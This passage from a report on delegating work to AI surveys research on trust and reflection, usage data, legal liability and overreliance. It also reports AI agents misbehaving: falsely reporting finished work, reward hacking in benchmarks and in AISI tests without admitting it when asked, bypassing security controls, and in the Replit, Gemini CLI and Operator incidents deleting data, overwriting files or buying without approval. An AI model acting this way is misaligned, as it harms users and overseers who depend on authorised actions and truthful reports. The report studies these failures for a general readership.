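Choudhuri and colleagues tested the earlier part of the cycle by surveying 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students who reported more trust in generative AI also tended to report using it more routinely (a standardised coefficient of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship). Those who used it more routinely tended to report less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and a weaker need to understand the material (−0.21)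 in their coursework.

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and reported less of all three habits. The relationships were much the same for students in earlier and later years, and for those with more and less experience of AI, so familiarity with the technology did not appear to protect them.

The survey was cross-sectional, so the researchers questioned each student only once. They can show that heavy users report less reflection, but not that AI use reduced it. Students who already disliked reflecting may have turned to AI more readily, or a heavy workload may have caused both heavy use and less reflection. The analysis suggests that trust affects thinking by changing how much students use AI, but this order comes from the researchers' theory, since each student answered all the questions within a few minutes. The researchers say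 that they report associations, not causes.

They also did not measure students' ability to work without AI, so the claim that losing practice leads people to delegate again remains untested. A proper test would follow students from before they started using AI, or randomly choose which students get access, and record both their unaided skill and their later decisions to delegate.

Other evidence is consistent with the cycle but doesn't confirm it. In the survey of 289 adults, people who had used AI for a task wanted to hand over more of it. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports that consumers hand over control gradually and that experience with AI helps predict who is ready first. Experience may make people more willing to delegate, but people who were already willing also gain more experience.

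### How often people delegate whole tasks

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use the company's AI model, Claude, found that "directive" conversations rose from 27% to 39% of those on the Claude.ai chat service during 2025. Anthropic classes a conversation as directive when the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. The figures are widely repeated as a measure of delegation to AI, but they do not show what share of people delegate, or what share of their tasks they delegate. A directive conversation can be a request to translate one document, and the classification doesn't record whether the user checked the result.

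The increase had also partly reversed by November, when the directive share was down to 32%, according to the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). The table also shows two broader categories: automated use, which includes directive conversations, and collaborative use, in which people learn from Claude, refine a task with it or get feedback.

| Claude.ai conversations | Directive | All automated use | Collaborative use |
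|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged more collaborative use. It still sees an underlying trend towards automation, though the August figure overstated it. By February 2026 the collaborative share had barely changed, at 53% according to PPC Land.

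Chat use is becoming a poor measure of the trend, because people can now give whole tasks to agents instead. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its products. When people produced a blog post or article, the typical conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, had a single human prompt. Claude Code users left more of the decisions to the AI for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model. Product design may therefore influence how much people delegate, though people who choose Claude Code may also be more inclined to delegate already.

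The same edition includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Those who delegated most expected AI to take on more of their work, but they reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else, which gives no sign of the decline that the habit cycle predicts. However, people can lose a skill without noticing, and Anthropic accepts that the survey does not rule this out. Experience also does not always lead to more delegation, at least in chat. In Anthropic's figures from February 2026, users with at least six months' experience worked with Claude more collaboratively than newcomers, who more often handed over a task in one request.

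Estimates of how many people in the general public use AI agents vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports on a survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agentic AI. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reports on a survey of 2,026 adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, in which 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. Respondents probably understood the term differently, and many may have counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent. Although most people in the SEON survey used what they considered an agent every week, half were uncomfortable with one using their credit card, even for a purchase they had requested.

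### Pressure from employers and deadlines

Some people delegate because their job leaves them little choice. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Once an employer redesigns a job on the assumption that an agent does part of it, an employee who prefers to do that part by hand may struggle to keep up.

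The volume of work can also discourage checking. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Anthropic sells the product, and its workforce is far from typical. Neither study tests whether pressure makes people delegate tasks they would rather keep. There is even less evidence on deadlines. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that people scrutinise AI output less in settings that reward immediate efficiency, but their survey did not measure time pressure.

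## When the AI acts wrongly on a person's behalf

An agent that can do a job may still do it in a way the user never wanted. It may ignore an instruction, change things nobody asked it to change, or report work it has not done. Mittal and colleagues call these cases "agentic delegation failures" and judge them by what the user expected. For example, an agent that can't fix a piece of code counts if it reports that it has, but not merely because it tried and failed.

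### What users report

The researchers collected 163,487 posts that about 83,000 people wrote between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of them devoted to coding tools, AI agents or language models. They read posts by hand until they had 15 descriptions of failures from each community, and used these to draft a list of categories. A language model then searched larger and larger samples for failures missing from the list. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups and takes its name from the groups' initials.

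A second program, also based on a language model, labelled the whole collection. It found failures in 4,367 posts. Some posts described more than one, so there were 6,623 failures in total.

| Group | Share of instances | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failures | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence failures | 26.8% | Violating an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
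| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundary failures | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norm violations | 6.8% | Expressing more certainty than warranted (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group is a single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The group is a single category |

The most common complaint is about an agent that keeps running without making progress, which mainly wastes time and usage fees. Four other categories can do a delegator more damage: violated instructions, false reports, actions outside the task, and consequential or hard-to-reverse steps taken without asking. The last is the smallest of these, at 4.2% of the instances, and the four together make up about 35%.

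False reports are especially troublesome because they can hide the other failures. One agent reported that it had updated all fifteen files when it had left one unchanged, and the user learned of this only later. Someone who reads such a report has little reason to open the files.

Users also complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask permission (276 instances) as about agents that asked unnecessarily (81). Few people would bother to post about a needless question, so the real gap may be smaller.

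Over the 18 months, adherence failures, such as ignored instructions and abandoned plans, fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of monthly complaints, while termination and resource failures made up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them longer, more complex jobs. But the shares must add up to 100%, so a fall in one group's share raises the share of the rest, even if those failures have not become more frequent.

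### Why the Reddit figures are not failure rates

The 13.0% figure is the share of reported failures that involved a violated instruction, not the share of instructions that agents violate. To calculate a failure rate, the researchers would need to know how many tasks users delegated, including successful tasks that nobody wrote about. For the same reason, the share of posts that described a failure (2.7%) doesn't measure how often agents fail.

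The posts also come largely from programmers, and people are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures. The labelling program was set to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

The Reddit shares would be misleading if read as rates. In a follow-up study, the researchers asked 73 users of AI agents which failures they had experienced. Ranking the 23 categories by experience gave an order essentially uncorrelated with their ranking by Reddit share (ρ = 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit instances.

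### Users expect severe failures to be harder to notice

Most of the 73 participants worked in software engineering or research, and they used agents very often. In July and August 2026, each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures. They rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice on five-point scales.

Participants tended to expect the more severe categories of failure to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating (4.24), followed by exposing information (4.14). Participants also considered consequential actions without permission and false reports of work done to be severe and hard to catch. Asking for permission unnecessarily (1.93) and stopping too early (2.35) were among the least severe. This makes sense because an agent that stops early leaves an obvious gap, while one that switches off a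 security check may leave everything apparently working.

These ratings are expectations, and the researchers did not test whether participants could spot the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who only considered it plausible. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation, because few participants had experienced the failures that sounded worst. But people can report only the failures they have discovered. Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls had experienced one, and others may have without knowing it.

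Participants who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again. One had discarded everything an agent changed and redone the fix by hand, yet rated the episode only slightly serious. But the researchers recruited people who still delegate regularly, so the study would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a disastrous loss. Its results are therefore weak evidence that most failures do little harm.

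### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests can show what share of tasks an agent handles wrongly, because the tester knows how many it attempted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Researchers call this "reward hacking", in which the agent satisfies whatever check it faces without doing the job properly, or does something it shouldn't to get the job done. In one scenario described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

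Gray Swan has tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The results vary enormously.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
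| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The model a person delegates to can therefore matter a lot. Small differences between the top models mean less, because the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The scenarios are designed to give agents an opportunity to cheat, so a user shouldn't expect the same rates in everyday work. Other tests show that the set-up strongly affects the result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also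 cheated. A user whose agent shares work with other agents may therefore face a higher risk than a test of a single agent suggests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute found that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" (quoted in CyberScoop), so a user can't count on uncovering cheating by asking the agent.

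Cheating may feature so little in user reports because a successful cheat looks like finished work. Deceptive optimisation made up only 1.9% of the Reddit instances, and just 4 of the 17 people asked about it in the follow-up study had experienced it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents that combine overreach with deception, and in five of these the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Someone using an agent to organise their tax records is less likely to have such monitoring than a company with a security team.

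### Delegation regret

A user may regret that an agent acted without explicit authorisation, even when it carried out their request competently. *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026) calls this delegation regret. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking that an assignment was ready to submit.

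Students reacted far more strongly to the email than to the other tasks. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least with the email. All 20 objected that it had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first, in case they wanted to add or leave out context.

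The researchers distinguish delegation regret from two older problems. One is misplaced trust, in which people rely on a system that turns out to be wrong. The other is automation surprise, a term from research on aircraft cockpits, in which people don't understand what a system did or why, even if it acted correctly.

The same email could produce any of these reactions. If it asks the professor about the wrong assignment, the student has trusted the agent too much. If the student later finds it in the sent folder and can't work out why it is there, the student experiences automation surprise. If the message is accurate and the student knows why the agent sent it, but wanted to read it first, the student feels delegation regret. Making the agent more accurate would help with misplaced trust but not with delegation regret, which calls for letting the student approve the message before it goes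 out.

The evidence for treating regret as a separate problem is suggestive but limited. Students rated the email as less successful (3.70) than any other result (4.30 or higher), so some of their discomfort may have been dissatisfaction with the text. The email also differed from the other tasks in several ways at once: it was irreversible, another person would see it, and it could affect the student's reputation. In the planning task, 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder. The study counts this as delegation regret, but it looks at least as much like automation surprise.

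The student had told the agent to send the email, so the agent had permission in any ordinary sense. The student regretted the email because of a condition they had not mentioned. A seller, a bank or a court will usually start from the permission the user gave, and may never learn about the unstated condition.

### Deleted data and unwanted purchases

Reward Hacking in the Wild is a searchable collection of 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. About 17% involved destructive actions. A language model rated the damage as negligible or minor in 79% of the incidents, significant in 17%, and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. These are shares of reported incidents, so they have the same limitations as the Reddit figures, and nobody verified the individual reports. An accompanying essay, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, puts the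 worst losses at thousands of dollars and argues that they aren't larger only because people still give agents small jobs.

Three cases from 2025 show how ordinary requests can go wrong.

**The Replit database.** In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the records permanently. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

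The same month, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some experimental files into a new folder. The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. Instead of moving the files, it gave each one the missing folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before. Gupta had not asked the agent to delete anything, and it could have saved the files by checking that the folder existed.

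In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking for approval. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked first. The loss was trivial, but an agent with access to the same card could have bought something much more expensive.

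In each case the owner of the data or the card noticed the damage quickly. People are less likely to notice a loss when an agent completes the task but gets them a poor deal.

### When agents negotiate for consumers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by researchers including Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland, simulated a market in which AI agents bargained for both buyers and sellers over products such as electronics, vehicles and homes. Each buyer's agent was given a budget, and each seller's agent was given the wholesale price. Some models consistently got better deals than others, so a consumer with a weaker model than the seller's would tend to pay more. Agents also made mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or paying more than the listed price.

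Unlike the simulation, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real money. In it, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Each had a budget of $100, and the agents agreed 186 deals in the run that Anthropic honoured with real exchanges. In parallel runs, the company randomly assigned some employees Claude Haiku 4.5 and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The people with the weaker model got worse deals on average, but they rated the fairness of their deals about the same as everyone else did.

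The sums were small, and colleagues trading old possessions are much friendlier than car dealers, but it matters that the employees didn't notice. A person who sells a bicycle for $40 sees that the agent found a buyer, but not that another agent might have got $60, and the transaction log contains no error. If better models cost more, people who can afford them could also gain an advantage over those who can't, in transactions where everyone appears to have followed the rules.

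People have little legal recourse when an AI negotiates a bad deal for them. Courts generally don't release people from a contract just because they could have bargained harder, and an AI doesn't exceed its authority just by negotiating poorly.

### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have already decided many times who is responsible for an AI system's mistake when a lawyer files its work. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and reference numbers. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, includes it among decisions in which a party relied on content invented by AI.

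The number of cases has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. In Britain, the barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

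Not all of the cases counted here ended in a sanction, and some involved people who represented themselves. The count may have grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations. The true number of filings with invented cases is unknown, since the database can't include filings that nobody caught.

Courts usually don't need to work out which program produced an error. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. As Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) explains, the court never established where the citations came from. It held that lawyers must verify authorities whether or not they use AI, struck the arguments that relied on the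 fictitious cases, and referred the matter for possible discipline.

That last step also harmed the lawyer's client, who lost those arguments even though clients can rarely check a lawyer's citations.

Buying specialised software doesn't remove the duty to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also reports a change to one US state's court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist.

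Holding the lawyer responsible is reasonable because the lawyer signs the brief, has the training to judge it and can look up a case in a few minutes. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent acts on its own and makes a mistake, because the user may have had no chance to check the action beforehand.

### Mistaken purchases

Suppose an agent orders ten office chairs when its user wanted one. In the United States, the user usually can't cancel the order just because no human approved it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews their actions.

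The Act lets individuals undo some errors in automated transactions. A shopper who types 10 instead of 1 may be able to undo the order if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the mistake and the shopper reports it promptly. But the rule covers errors an individual makes when dealing with the other party's electronic agent, and it doesn't clearly extend to errors by the individual's own agent.

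The ordinary law of mistake offers a narrower defence. A court may release a buyer if the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. It is less certain how this rule applies when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake that would justify undoing the trades, and upheld them. An order for ten chairs would be much harder to challenge, because offices often buy ten chairs.

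Protection against unauthorised payments may not help either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gives an agent a card to order furniture has probably authorised it to pay for furniture. It is unclear whether that authority extends to the nine extra chairs, because these rules were written for people using cards.

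Consumers in the European Union have better protection for many online purchases. They can generally withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or their agent made the mistake. They may have to pay to return the goods, and the right doesn't cover some purchases, including food that spoils quickly, custom-made goods and passenger transport. A consumer could therefore return the chairs, but could get a refund for a flight booked for the wrong day only if the airline's terms allow it.

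The buyer could also try to recover the loss from the company that made the agent. A human agent who ignores instructions can owe the client compensation, but American agency law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so the program itself cannot be held liable. Developers limit their own liability in their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for users outside Europe, capped it at the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid over the previous 12 months.

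A revised EU directive on product liability gives some users a stronger claim. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if a defective program destroys or corrupts data they don't use for work. This could help someone whose agent deletes the family photographs, but it wouldn't help with the chairs, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

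### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for the failure of an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the system's design had left the operators with confusing information and little time to respond.

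Someone who delegates to an AI agent can end up in a similar position. The agent may take hundreds of steps while the user sees only a summary, which may be false. If something goes wrong, other people will ask why the user didn't check. But unlike a plant operator, whose employer chose the system, a private user usually chose to use the agent and enjoys the benefits. An employee whose company requires them to use an agent is closer to Elish's operators.

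Elish's idea is about blame, which is separate from financial loss. Gupta lost his files whether or not anyone blamed him for using the agent. An employee may take the blame for a mistake the employer pays for.

### Does the delegator keep the liability and lose the control?

A common complaint about AI agents is that the person delegating keeps the liability but loses control. Mateescu gives a milder account of delegation in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, in which the principal gives up some direct control in return for expertise, and responsibility is redistributed rather than removed.

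A person who delegates a task to an AI system is usually liable to others for its errors. A court will hold a lawyer responsible for a brief, and a seller will generally expect payment for an order, whatever software produced it. The same applies to companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer had relied on the chatbot's answer and did not have to bear the loss, because the airline had deployed the chatbot. However, withdrawal rights and product liability shift some losses away from the delegator.

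The part of the complaint about control applies less consistently. The lawyers in the citation cases had enough control, since they could have looked up every case before filing, so the complaint doesn't describe them well. Fowler controlled whether Operator could use his account, but not the decision to pay. Lemkin had given a clear order that would have prevented the deletion if the agent had obeyed it. The complaint best fits his situation and the 13.0% of reported failures in which agents violated explicit instructions, because these users exercised control and it didn't work.

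Fowler and Lemkin arguably accepted the risk when they gave an agent access to a card or a database. Mateescu sets a higher standard for consent, under which delegation is legitimate only if users can choose which activities to delegate and can withdraw their permission. Under this standard, accepting a provider's general terms isn't enough. But this is a proposal for how agents should work, and a seller who has delivered ten chairs doesn't have to meet it before asking for payment.

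A more practical approach, familiar from the economics of accident law, is to place a loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. For invented citations, that is the lawyer, who can check them in a few minutes with a legal database. For the order of ten chairs, it depends on whether the agent showed the user the quantity before paying. For Lemkin's database, it was almost certainly Replit, which could have kept its agent away from live data with one change to its system, while its customers could only repeat an instruction and hope that the agent followed it.

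## Accepting wrong answers: overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong output when the person could have avoided the error. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output that would have helped. A person who accepts a wrong answer still makes the final decision, whereas the user of an agent that deletes a database may have no chance to step in.

Consider a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks a chatbot whether she can safely take a particular painkiller with them.

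| | She accepts the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | She benefits from the advice | Underreliance: she goes without a safe painkiller, or takes one she was right to be warned about |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance, if she could have avoided the error | She avoids the error |

If the leaflet in the box warns against the combination, she could have avoided the error by reading it. If no source available to her mentioned the risk, she was unlucky rather than overreliant. Researchers seldom know what a person could have found out, so they compare people's final answers with those they gave before seeing the AI's answer, or with the answers of people who had no AI.

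Trust and automation bias are easy to confuse with overreliance. Trust is an attitude, so the woman can trust the chatbot and still read the leaflet. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's cue instead of seeking and weighing other evidence, which in her case means not reading the leaflet. It can also make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, whether or not the answer is right. Someone who takes a painkiller on a chatbot's correct advice without a second thought has surrendered, but she has not overrelied, because the answer was right. She would have overrelied without surrendering if the advice was wrong and she accepted it after reading the leaflet and misunderstanding it.

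### Shaw and Nave's experiments

The main evidence on cognitive surrender comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

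Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. They did not know that its instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, which the paper summarises as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15. The chatbot group's averages include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chat. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

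Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from an average of 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The other two experiments tested whether this pattern holds under different conditions. In the second, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

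| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit* | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds* | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*The chatbot columns cover only people who used it at least twice.

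With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who used the chatbot regularly solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and only about one in eight when it was wrong. People working alone without a time limit solved 46.9%. There was no reliable evidence that time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

Together, pay and feedback made people more selective. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. But they still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The experiment didn't test pay and feedback separately, so it can't show which helped. Few consequential tasks provide such quick feedback.

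People who were better at resisting wrong answers tended to trust AI less, enjoy effortful thinking more, and score higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Trust also predicts how much people want to delegate, so those who delegate the most may be the least likely to catch a mistake. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) gives employers a similar warning based on the experiments.

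Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI but stay in charge of their own reasoning. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they submitted its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted each of these cases as surrender. However, this measure doesn't show how carefully people thought about the answer. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people are most likely to think of themselves. Someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents and got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered, although the chatbot only confirmed their mistake. The fall in accuracy compared with people working alone is therefore a better measure of the damage than the share of wrong answers people followed.

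### When deferring to the AI pays off

These results can be used to estimate how accurate an AI must be before access to it helps on average. Let *p* be the share of questions it gets right. Using the rounded effects from the first experiment, access adds 25 points of accuracy on the questions it gets right and removes 15 points on the rest. The two effects cancel out when

25*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 15/40, or 37.5%. Even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right would have improved the average score. That is less strange than it sounds, because people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so a wrong chatbot often had no correct answer to spoil.

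In a consequential task, a harmful error can cost far more than an extra correct answer is worth. If it costs ten times as much, the equation becomes

25*p* = 10 × 15(1 − *p*)

and *p* rises to 150/175, or about 86%. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time would then leave its users worse off, despite giving them more correct answers. Over 100 questions, they would gain 20 correct answers and lose 3, but the 3 would count as 30. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 98%.

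This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the effects measured with these puzzles are the same in other tasks. They varied even within the experiments. In the third one, the break-even accuracy, with errors and gains counted equally, was about 31% for people without pay or feedback and about 53% for those with both. The second group did much better alone, so they had less to gain from correct advice and more to lose from wrong advice. By the same logic, an accountant needs a more accurate AI than most taxpayers do to benefit from its advice.

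The calculation also supports an argument for deferring to AI:

1. On some tasks, the AI is right more often than the person.
2. The person can't tell which of its answers are wrong.
3. Overriding it will therefore replace more right answers than wrong ones, and the person will do best by accepting them all.

Shaw and Nave partly agree. They write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal.

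In an experiment on AI advice, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5%, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Their decisions were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

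Being more sceptical in general doesn't solve the problem either. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. The participants who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (ρ = −0.42). People need to be able to tell correct advice from misleading advice, and according to the second premise of the argument, they can't.

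### People rarely know how accurate the AI is for their case

The usual reply to this argument is that people don't know *p* for the question in front of them. An average over many questions can hide large differences between products, cases and ways of asking.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to questions that patients might ask. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Anthropic's Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama 3. The doctors rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for both Llama and GPT-4o. A patient using one of these chatbots had no easy way of knowing how often its answers were problematic.

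Accuracy also varies with the patient's condition. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* tested whether models could tell if patients should seek emergency care, see a doctor or look after themselves at home. With an ordinary prompt, the models identified both emergencies in the test every time and 82.5% of the non-emergency cases that needed a doctor, but only 13.4% of the cases where self-care was enough. Patients can't tell which of these figures applies to them without knowing how serious their condition is, and that is what they are asking the model. Across all the prompts tested, 88% of the errors were too cautious. Such errors mostly lead to lost time, expense and worry, so the harm an error would do can be as hard for patients to predict as its likelihood.

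A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how much information it has. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes research in which chatbots were wrong 80% of the time when they had only a patient's first few details, but did well once they had more. People at home usually have only those first few details.

Even institutions with plenty of data can fail to notice a high error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so none of them could judge the model's overall accuracy.

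The reply is persuasive for most private delegators, but it doesn't show that they should rely on themselves. People don't know their own error rate either, and even experts can do badly on hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), unaided doctors chose the best treatment in 47.1% of their decisions about complex written cases. The case for deferring to the AI is strongest when there is good evidence about similar questions and an error would do little harm, as when converting a restaurant bill into another currency. When an error could be severe, uncertainty about *p* is a reason to get an independent check, such as a call to a pharmacist, rather than to choose between the AI's guess and one's own.

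### Doctors who receive wrong advice

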